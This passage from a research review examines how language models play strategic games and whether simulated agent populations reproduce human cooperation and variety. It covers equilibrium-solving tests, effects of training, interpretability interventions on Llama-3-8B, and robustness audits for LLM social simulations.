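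Deployment also adds risks that don't appear in simulations with fixed opponents. Sellers can try thousands of phrasings on a popular shopping agent and keep whichever gets the highest price. The imbalances measured so far come mostly from models that had not interacted before and had no chance to learn each other's behavior.

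## Evidence on causes: altered games, training and model internals

Records of play can't show why a model played as it did. A model that plays a familiar game correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it from a textbook, and one that cooperates may have learned to in training or may just be reacting to the word "cooperate". To find out which, researchers have to change something, such as the wording of the game, the model's training or its internal activity, and see whether the play changes too.

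### Recalling an equilibrium or computing it

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They report that it solves named textbook games perfectly. They then gave it zero-sum games as tables of random payoffs, with no names or story, and asked for both players' equilibrium probabilities.

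They divided each answer's exploitability by twice the gap between the game's largest and smallest payoffs, and counted anything below 0.10 as a success. Fairly large errors could therefore pass. The biased Row in the earlier matching pennies example, who shows heads 70 percent of the time, has an exploitability of 0.4. Payoffs in that game run from −1 to 1, so dividing by 4 gives 0.10, exactly at the cutoff. The test was also lenient because the model had four attempts at each game and only the best counted. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

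| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Untrained model, shown three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Fixed rule: pick the action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on a solver's answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on exploitability scores only | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The untrained model solved only a third of the random 2×2 games and did much worse than a simple rule that never randomises. Trouble with mixed strategies can't fully explain this, because about two-thirds of these games have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

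The gap between named and anonymous games suggests that the model had been recalling answers, but the games differed in more than their names. Textbook games have familiar payoffs and often simple solutions, while the anonymous games required the model to write two sets of probabilities in a fixed format. Formatting errors alone can produce a low score. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, solved about 1 percent of the games, but only 8 percent of its answers were in a usable form, so its score is little evidence of how well it reasons.

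### What training on small games repaired

Nie and colleagues trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter model on 2×2 and 3×3 games only, drawing new payoffs each time so that the model could not memorise answers. They trained some copies on a solver's answers and rewarded others for low exploitability without revealing the solution. Three training runs with the second method reached 58, 40 and 14 percent on 5×5 games.

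Both methods improved play on games larger than any in training. The solver-trained model solved 61 percent of 5×5 games, or 33 percent when only its first answer counted. Some of the gain may come from learning the format, but that can't explain why a trained model chooses good probabilities for games of a new size.

Neither method helped with random 12×12 games, where success stayed close to zero. To find out why, the team hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables. The added rows gave Row a lower payoff than anything in the original game, so Row should never choose them. Once Row ignores those rows, the added columns leave Column worse off than anything in the original game, so Column should ignore them too, and the equilibrium is the same as in the 3×3 game. The solver-trained model succeeded in 95 percent of these padded games, but in only 6 percent when the padding was random, which changes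 the equilibrium. It also solved 83 percent of ordinary 3×3 games when irrelevant text made the prompt as long as one for a 12×12 game.

So neither the length of the prompt nor the size of the table explains the failure. The results don't establish Nie and colleagues' further claim that the model had learned to discard bad actions. They argue that a model that merely spotted the familiar 3×3 block should have succeeded with random padding too. But a model that solved only the block and ignored everything else would succeed with the first kind of padding and fail with the random kind, which is what happened. Scattering the original rows and columns through the padded table would be a better test.

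### Frontier models on newly generated games

The largest current models may not fail in the same way. The closest test of them is *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which used software to generate new two-player betting games with hidden cards. The models can't have memorised solutions to these games, which didn't exist during their training, but they can still apply knowledge of poker.

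The team solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate. In 99.1 percent of its decisions, it chose a move with the highest average payoff against the equilibrium opponent.

This is strong evidence against pure recall in frontier models, but it doesn't show that they play the equilibrium, because, as in matching pennies, a player who never randomises can also break even against an equilibrium opponent. The models mostly did not randomise as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same position. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting the top models' predictability. They assume that the model's other moves are at equilibrium,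 so an opponent who exploited the whole pattern might gain more.

Another experiment changed what the models knew about their opponents. The models played against fixed programs, with or without a description of the program's strategy in the prompt. Scores on five solved games ran from 0 for the worst possible reply to the program to 1 for the best. Adding the description raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71 to 1.01, where scores above 1 reflect luck with the cards. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. The two stronger models could therefore work out an almost perfect reply once they knew the strategy, so their shortfall came from their beliefs about the opponent, while Llama failed to use the information it was given.

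### Changing only the words

A cleaner test of recall keeps the payoffs the same and changes only how the prompt describes them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran this test in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Four open models from 2024 played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, answering with one word each round. Each row of the table shows cooperation rates, in percent, after one further change to the prompt.

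| | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name, neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", and did so less often once those names were removed. The first prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so ignorance of the solution doesn't explain their cooperation. The smallest model's behavior looks more like recall, because it defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated far more when it didn't. However, there were only a few runs of each altered prompt, and this model's results varied widely between runs.

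Cooperation may be rational here. The models were prompted to maximise their payoff "over many rounds", with no number specified, so cooperation could be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The word "Cooperate" might also serve as a focal point that helps two players coordinate on that equilibrium. This justification wouldn't apply in a one-shot version with the same two sets of labels.

Models also often failed to play equilibrium strategies when actions had neutral labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random 2×2 games with actions called Circle and Square. Qwen2.5-72B's choice frequencies came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of the games, and Llama-3-70B's in none. The models had to answer in one word and couldn't write out calculations, so current models with a reasoning mode could do much better.

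### How assistant training could change play

People who rate an assistant's answers tend to prefer fair and cooperative ones. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a standard formula to explain how training on such ratings could also narrow a model's choices. If P₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer x and r is the reward for that answer, the ideal result of training is

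$$P(x) \propto P_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. Suppose a base model cooperates half the time and cooperation earns 1 more unit of reward than defection. With β = 0.5 the trained model cooperates 88 percent of the time, and with β = 0.2 over 99 percent. A modest preference among raters can thus produce a model that almost always makes the same choice. This could also help explain why instruction-tuned models are worse than base models at following stated odds. But the formula doesn't guarantee that ratings of ordinary conversations will carry over to games, or that the favoured action will be the cooperative one.

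*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how training affects play in seven families of small open models. For each family, it compared the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played together for 200 rounds. The first four rows of the table give average cooperation rates, in percent, when the models could see up to 40 past rounds.

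| | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Volunteering to pay for a shared benefit | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Joint project that needs enough contributors | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Change when visible history grows from 2 rounds to 40, six games (points) | −1 | −8 | −11 |

This contradicts the simple view that assistant training makes models more cooperative. It also differs from the result of Teo's experiment with Qwen 2.5, where instruction-tuned models contributed more than base models in a ten-round public goods game. The length of play may explain part of the difference. In one-shot public goods games, the preference-trained versions in Liu and colleagues' experiment contributed 9 percentage points more than the versions trained only on examples, but the gap disappeared over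 200 rounds. Models that retaliate quickly and forgive slowly may start out cooperating and end up defecting, because one defection can lead to another.

The base models' higher cooperation rates may partly reflect random choice rather than goodwill. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. In the public goods game, their contributions fell by only about 3 points as contributing became more expensive, compared with about 10 for the trained versions. Some of the drop in cooperation after training may therefore come from the models responding more to the payoffs. But random choice can't explain the 87 percent in the joint project.

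Most of the change appeared after training on example answers and before any training on preferences, so the reward formula can't be the main explanation in these model families. Example answers can also narrow a model's behavior, because developers select them for the same qualities that raters like. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) makes this point about prose style.

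Shapira and colleagues found another effect of training when they asked 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71, and its predictions were also closer to equilibrium. They conclude that training teaches models how people should behave, which poorly predicts what people do once they start retaliating and bluffing.

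That conclusion confuses the behavior that raters approve of with the behavior that game theory prescribes. In a prisoner's dilemma, raters would probably approve of cooperation, but the equilibrium is to defect. A tuned model may also predict that others will defect and still cooperate itself. These results are therefore better evidence about the models' beliefs than about their goals.

### Activity inside the model

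Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the source of cooperation inside Llama-3-8B. The model passes a prompt through 32 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible next token. The researchers applied this final step after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which action would score highest if the model stopped there.

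Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used prompts in which both players had defected in every round so far. Up to layer 23 (counting from 0), the scores favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 percent at layer 30 and fell to 39 percent at the last layer. They call the late rise a cooperative override. It did not appear when the actions were named Circle and Square.

They next switched off attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the prompt. Switching off the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the final probability by only 4 percentage points, so those heads evidently aren't responsible for the effect. The method itself worked, since switching off all 32 heads in one earlier layer changed the probability by 22 points.

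Finally, they changed the model's internal activity directly. They averaged the activity at layer 22 over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Subtracting some of this direction at three layers raised the probability of "Defect" from 61 to over 99 percent, and adding enough of it raised "Cooperate" to 97 percent. They also set the amount of this direction at a single layer, for the last token only. As they raised that amount, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent, and the model still wrote fluent text. Random directions had only erratic effects.

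This is causal evidence for a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The percentages compare only the two action words, at a point where the model was about to write something else. Even at the most cooperative setting, it continued with "Please make a decision, and we". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not show that the altered model plays a whole game differently.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents cooperation. In the stag hunt, adding it to the model's activations pushed the model towards hunting hare, the less cooperative choice. When the researchers repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a quite different direction, and fixing the amount of this new direction in the activations had little effect.

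All the interventions were on Llama-3-8B, which mostly defects in the named game, so they don't directly explain why the larger models cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have only logit-lens readings for two of the larger models. The final probability of "Cooperate" was 39 percent in Llama-3-8B, 59 percent in Qwen2.5-72B and 82 percent in Llama-3-70B. These probabilities don't match how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step, although Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say they do. By their own measure, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time in that mode and was the closest of the three to equilibrium.

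When an earlier form of the lens method was also applied to the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Cooperate" reached about 99 percent and the last layer did not reduce it. In this model, assistant training therefore seems to have restrained a cooperative tendency learned from the original training text.

### One defector among cooperators

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models with each other. Any two of the three larger models cooperated in every round when they gave one-word answers. When one of these larger models played Llama-3-8B, both sides soon defected almost all the time, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe as contagion in a mixed population.

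The result shows that the larger models' cooperation depended on how their partner behaved. They reacted sensibly, since defecting is the best reply to a partner who always defects. But all of these games had two players, so the result isn't evidence that one defector would undo cooperation in a larger group, where the other members might keep cooperating with one another.

### Testing Teo's theory

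Teo theorizes that people deviate from the classical solution because they can't fully compute it, while models retrieve it from their training text. If so, models should not show this deviation in well-known games. In new games, where they have no solution to retrieve, they should deviate differently from people.

The small Qwen model fits this quite well, since it knew the textbook games and failed on anonymous ones. Frontier models fit less well, because they made few outright mistakes in newly generated betting games. Teo allows for models that calculate, and expects their limits to depend on how much computing power they can use. Frontier models' failure to randomise could count as the predicted deviation, but they also fail to randomise in matching pennies, even though textbooks give the solution.

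Cooperation is a bigger problem for Teo's theory. If models all retrieved the same solution, they should make similar choices in famous games. However, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that their cooperation rates varied widely. Those rates pool different games and opponents, so the range alone doesn't refute the theory. The larger models in the label experiment are stronger evidence against it, because they cooperated in every round even though the prompt contained the solution and they didn't need to retrieve it.

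The version of matching pennies in *Do Language Models Mix?* tests the retrieval claim even more directly. Teo says that a human-like deviation that appears unprompted in a well-known game would refute the claim if it had certain properties, such as varying with the situation and surviving a change of wording. The game comes from a well-known paper, and the prompt didn't invite human-like behavior, yet all six reasoning models let their own prize influence their choices, as people do. This deviation varied with the prize and survived changes of letters and order. However, Foster didn't test full paraphrases, and a one-shot game can't show the dependence on past rounds that Teo also requires.

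Teo could reply that the classical solution need not be the Nash equilibrium, since the theory also allows level-k reasoning as a baseline where Nash is implausible, and a level-1 player would choose Top. But then the people who chose Top would also be following the baseline, and the supposed difference between people and models would disappear in this game.

A more basic problem is that training text contains reports of how people actually play and a lot of advice to cooperate, as well as solutions. Teo relies on this to explain why models can imitate human biases on request. Retrieval alone does not explain why a model would choose the equilibrium over the rest of that material when nobody has asked for either.

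### Which explanations have causal support

The table sorts the main explanations by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Explanation | Evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" raise cooperation | Causal: new labels, same payoffs | Three larger open models from 2024 |
| Poor calculation causes failures in unfamiliar games | Causal in part: training on small games helped with larger ones | Qwen3.5-9B |
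| Not knowing the opponent's strategy lowers earnings | Causal: the prompt revealed the strategy | Clearest for GPT-5.4 |
| A direction in the model's activity favours cooperation | Causal for the odds of two words, not for play | Llama-3-8B |
| Assistant training lowers cooperation in long games | Causal in part: versions of the same model, but each stage changed many things | Seven small open families |
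| A developer's training methods set how cooperative its models are | Correlation | 25 models |
| Models pick one action because they see no need to randomise | Mostly stated reasons | Six models in matching pennies |

Affonso attributes the differences between developers to training, but developers also differ in their data and model designs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Affonso also found that models which cooperated more did not ask for smaller shares when bargaining, so the differences don't point to a general trait of generosity.

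The models' stated reasons are even weaker evidence, because Foster devised the categories for sorting them after reading them, and the commercial models gave only summaries of their reasoning. The random-number tool allows a partial check. A model that chose one action only because it couldn't randomise should use the tool when it's available. Claude Haiku 5.5 did, but Gemma 4 mostly ignored the tool once Row's prize had grown, so having to pick one action can't fully explain Gemma 4's play.

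## Simulated populations compared with human ones

People who simulate a town or a market usually want to estimate a total, such as how many people will cooperate or change jobs. Some of the agents' departures from human behaviour cancel out in that total, but others add up because copies of one model tend to depart in the same direction.

### Passing for a typical person

Early results looked promising. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023; published in PNAS in 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six classic games, 30 times in each role, and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students. For each comparison, they drew one chatbot choice and one human choice at random, and the one more common among people won. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won about 45 percent of comparisons and lost 31 percent, with the rest tied. GPT-3.5 lost more often than it won.

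A player can do well on this test just by always making the most common human choice, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the first round of their prisoner's dilemma, 54.9 percent of people defected. An agent that always defected would tie with the defectors, beat the other 45.1 percent and never lose. A randomly drawn person wins only 24.8 percent of comparisons and loses as many. So a population with no variety at all would score as more human than people do. (GPT-4 did badly in this particular game. It cooperated in 91.7 percent of first rounds and won 3.8 percent of comparisons.)

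GPT-4's choices varied less than people's. When it divided money, it always offered exactly half. Mei and colleagues point out that a single person asked 30 times might be just as consistent. That is a fair defence when comparing a chatbot with one person, but it doesn't apply to a simulation that uses copies of GPT-4 to represent a whole town.

Newer models have the same problem. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, reran five of the games with eight more recent language models. Several beat people on the Turing test because they bunched around the most common human answer. They also gave the models 1,000 personas and asked how each persona would change its spending if its income rose or fell. For all but two of the models, choosing at random among the seven options would have matched the spread of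 human answers better.

### A human experiment rerun with models

A stricter comparison puts the agents into the same group situation as people and follows both over time. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, using a large prisoner's dilemma experiment in which each person played only with their neighbours in a network. Each round, a player makes one choice that applies to every neighbour. Two cooperating neighbours earn 7 each, a defector paired with a cooperator earns 10, and every other result earns nothing. A player with three cooperating neighbours out of four therefore earns 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

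The experiment used two networks, a lattice of 625 players with 4 neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control version of each network, players' neighbours changed every round. Like the human players, the simulated agents saw their neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round. Their prompts called the actions green and brown and described the neighbours as human, which substantially affected their behaviour.

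Nine open models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the main analysis. One of nine candidates was likely to come fairly close, so the chosen model's average on the lattice is weak evidence that language models behave like people. The other three conditions are a better test, though they belong to the same human experiment. The table gives the average cooperation rate and the spread (the standard deviation of individual players' rates).

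| | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Overall cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. With fixed neighbours, the agents cooperated about as much on the uneven network as on the lattice, matching the main finding of the human experiment. With changing neighbours, however, they cooperated 12 percentage points more on the uneven network, whereas people cooperated 3 points more. A researcher who had run only the simulation would have reported a network effect that people barely show. Most of these figures come from a single run, so they are rough.

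On the lattice, cooperation rates varied much less among simulated agents than among people, some of whom cooperated in most rounds and others in very few. The standard deviation across agents was 0.069. If every agent had cooperated at random 29.1 percent of the time, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.064 over 50 rounds, so in a game of about that length the agents barely differed from one another.

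Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a hypothetical population whose members all cooperate at random at the human average rate. On the lattice, the distance between this population's distribution of individual cooperation rates and the human one was 0.085, compared with 0.081 for their best simulation. The simulation therefore matched the variety among people hardly better than the random population did. The researchers infer that random choice largely explains this variety, but if it did, the random population's distance would be near zero.

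On the uneven network, the agents' spread nearly matched people's, probably because an agent with 2 neighbours read different prompts from an agent with 16 throughout the game, and each kept reacting to the same neighbours. When the neighbours changed every round, the agents' spread fell to 0.089 while people's rose to 0.209, so human variety evidently doesn't depend on keeping the same neighbours.

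Three obvious remedies left the lattice distribution much the same: drawing each agent's temperature at random between 0 and 2, telling agents that they were students, and giving them a gender. Qwen3 32B, the second-best match to the human data, also varied too little.

### The right total from the wrong rule

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated how often players cooperated after seeing a given share of their neighbours cooperate, separately for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. Among people, both relationships were nearly linear. Llama 4's reactions were often steeper and not linear. On the lattice, its response after a defection sloped in the opposite direction from people's. The typical error in the probability of cooperating was 0.24 after a defection and 0.40 after cooperation, which is larger than the average human cooperation rate.

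An error of that size can leave the total almost intact and still ruin a forecast. Suppose that half the members of two populations cooperate in each round. In the first, everyone cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the others do. In the second, everyone cooperates with probability 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share who cooperated last time, which also settles at one half. Now a government pays a fifth of each population to cooperate always. In the first population cooperation rises to 60 percent, because the other four-fifths carry on as before. In the second they respond to the extra cooperation and then to one another, and the rate x settles where

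$$x = 0.2 + 0.8\,(0.1 + 0.8x),$$

which is about 78 percent. Nobody could have told the two populations apart from their averages before the policy began.

Some of the human participants may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some agents with players that chose by coin flip. When these made up 20 percent of the players on the lattice, the simulated fluctuations followed the human ones more closely, and the typical error after cooperation fell from 0.40 to 0.26. The response after a defection still sloped the wrong way. The mix of random players and near-identical agents also didn't capture the full variety of human behavior.

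A population with 60 percent coin-flippers came closest to the human level of cooperation over time, with half the error of the pure Llama 4 population. Coin-flippers cooperate half the time, so adding them raises an average that was too low. A mostly random population can therefore fit the human curve better than the language model does, which is a good reason not to put much weight on matching the curve.

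### Extreme policies in a race game

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development brings 1.5 units of progress instead of 1 and a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. However, a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent.

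People chose unsafe development in 56 percent of the first five rounds, while the seven models' rates ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Software sorted all players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Sample size accounts for some of this difference, since each model had only 60 records and people had 340, but it can't easily explain why these models' games fell into so few patterns.

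Opus 5 nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so hardly any of its games were close to its 33 percent average. This consistency is not necessarily rational. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, playing safe throughout earns 59. Playing a single unsafe round would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even at the highest risk level, and earn about 99 on average. Playing safe might still be wise if the rival would retaliate.

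GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 percent, was almost the same as people's, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose moves were hard to predict from any of this information. A simulation built on GPT-5.4-nano would start with roughly the right amount of unsafe development but would probably be wrong about what happens when one company begins to act more safely.

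Giving agents personas with a realistic mix of risk attitudes would add some of the missing variety in behaviour, but for a reason that doesn't apply to people. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the results of a paid test of risk attitudes taken before the game had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015).

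Pham and colleagues warn against assuming that a model understands the game. Qwen2.5-7B answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so its failures are little evidence about Opus 5.

### Why lost variety distorts a policy test

A simulation can mislead a policymaker even when every agent follows a sensible rule, if they all follow the same one. Suppose 100 workers choose between an office job and a job at home that pays $5 an hour less. If the largest pay cuts they would accept are spread evenly from $0 to $10 an hour, half of them take the job at home. If all 100 instead value working at home at exactly $5 an hour, they are indifferent, and about half take it if they decide by coin toss. A subsidy that narrows the gap to $4 would then lead 10 more workers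 to switch in the varied population, but all of the roughly 50 remaining workers in the uniform one.

Saxena and colleagues used language models to repeat a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre had chosen between jobs with different pay and working conditions. As the pay gap changed, people moved gradually from one job to the other, while the models mostly switched abruptly. A simulation using these models would exaggerate the effect of a subsidy near the switching point and miss it elsewhere. The models were also almost never inattentive, whereas the original researchers estimated that 25 to 30 percent of applicants had chosen without paying attention, which further weakens the real response to a pay change.

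In supply chains, small changes in what customers buy grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of language-model agents reproduce the effect, but with much less variation in orders than human teams. Sharing information reduced the swings in every group of agents, whereas studies of people have found mixed results. The paper suggests that agents may be better than people at noticing the effect of a change. A company that relies on simulations with these agents to decide whether to pay for an information-sharing system could therefore be too confident that it will help.

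Saxena and colleagues propose using decision models, a recent type of AI model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. The four strongest came closer to the human distribution than the language models did in the games, the spending survey and the job choices. They are also faster and usually cheaper. They should help with simulating one-off decisions. In a repeated game, though, identical agents that draw from the same probabilities every round would end up with similar averages, so the simulation would need another source for the lasting differences between people.

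### Biases that emerge in groups

A group of agents can also develop a preference that none of them shows when tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) demonstrated this with a naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention that a larger group exists. With each of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the group still settled on a single name.

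When the names were Q and M, agents without memories picked each about half the time, but groups still settled on M more often. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this imbalance in Llama 3.1 to the third encounter. After one encounter, agents nearly always kept a name that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, which favours neither name. After two failures, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Each extra choice of M made the next match on M more likely, until everyone used it.

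The bias was thus already present in the individual agents, but only in how they responded to particular histories, so a test of the first move couldn't detect it. An experimenter could check all 1,365 possible histories for two names and a memory of five encounters, but ten names produce more than ten billion, so the practical way to detect the bias is to run the group.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may recognise a coordination game from their training text and reproduce the expected outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the literature contains nothing about which of two arbitrary names should win, and that the winner varies between models. This reply is convincing for the bias toward one name but less so for the agreement itself, which is unsurprising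 among agents that keep a name that worked and copy their partner's when it didn't.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement among models reflects reasoning, bias or chance. In the naming game, the answer depends partly on group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible history and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. In small groups, chance early in the game could decide which word the group chose. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A pilot with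 a handful of agents may therefore be a misleading guide to a simulation with thousands.

The models also differed in how many dissenting agents it took to overturn an established name. Flint Ashery and colleagues planted agents that always used the rival name, and the share needed to make the group switch ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent. If researchers used such agents to study how a new social norm spreads, the result would depend mostly on the choice of model.

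### When the total is all that matters

Simulation may still be useful when a researcher has human data for one situation, wants an average for a similar one and can tolerate an error of several percentage points, even if the individual agents are unrealistic. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept this use. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) also supports it. The main effects in its agent experiments correlated at 0.915 with those in human experiments, although the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less. The paper recommends human participants for research on variety, extreme behaviour or reactions to other people's intentions.

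A simulation should predict human behavior better than the assumption that nothing will change. In the network experiment, people cooperated at a rate of 0.368 on the lattice and 0.405 on the uneven network. Assuming no change between the networks therefore gives an error of 0.037, while using Llama 4's own rate on the uneven network gives an error of 0.091. The prediction improves if the model is used only to estimate the difference between the networks. Llama 4's cooperation rate was 0.023 higher on the uneven network than on the lattice, and adding this to the human rate on the lattice gives 0.391, an error of 0.014.

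The same method fails when the neighbours change every round. Adding Llama 4's difference to the human lattice rate gives 0.415, but the true figure is 0.322, so guessing no change would have been much more accurate. Both forecasts concern the same game, payoffs and two networks, and a researcher without the human results could not have known which one to trust. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends checking each model against people for each hypothesis, and using human data to estimate the size of an effect.

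## How to design experiments that allow for these departures

Researchers can write the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a list than when it was a paragraph. The same change shifted the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek v3.2.

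The format made a smaller difference when the opponent couldn't react. Against a program that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph. Its earnings with the list imply that it cooperated about 73 percent of the time. But *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, reports that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated only 23 percent of the time when both had the list. One early defection can set off a chain of retaliation. The gap between formats was also wider against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it was narrower for DeepSeek. Testing an agent against simple programs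 can therefore lead researchers to badly underestimate how much its prompt matters in a simulation.

The team didn't establish why the format matters. It may matter because a player maximising its payoff over ten rounds could reasonably either defect throughout or build up cooperation, and the format tips the model towards one of these plans. The software also counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. The team recorded these cases, so anyone with the data can check whether they matter, but it is safer to exclude unreadable replies from the cooperation rate and report them separately.

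### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a checklist of things to vary before drawing a conclusion. Some are parts of the simulated situation, such as the model, the agents' goals, how much they remember or who meets whom. Others affect only how the prompt conveys that situation, such as the prompt's layout, the order of the instructions or the way past rounds are displayed.

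Researchers can't vary everything, so how much they should test depends on the claim. A researcher who only suggests a hypothesis should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs more testing, including changes to the parts of the simulation that the explanation relies on, and advice on policy needs the most. Ye and colleagues also ask for more testing when the simulation is open-ended or mistakes would be costly, and for tests on several model families before anyone makes claims about "LLM agents" in general.

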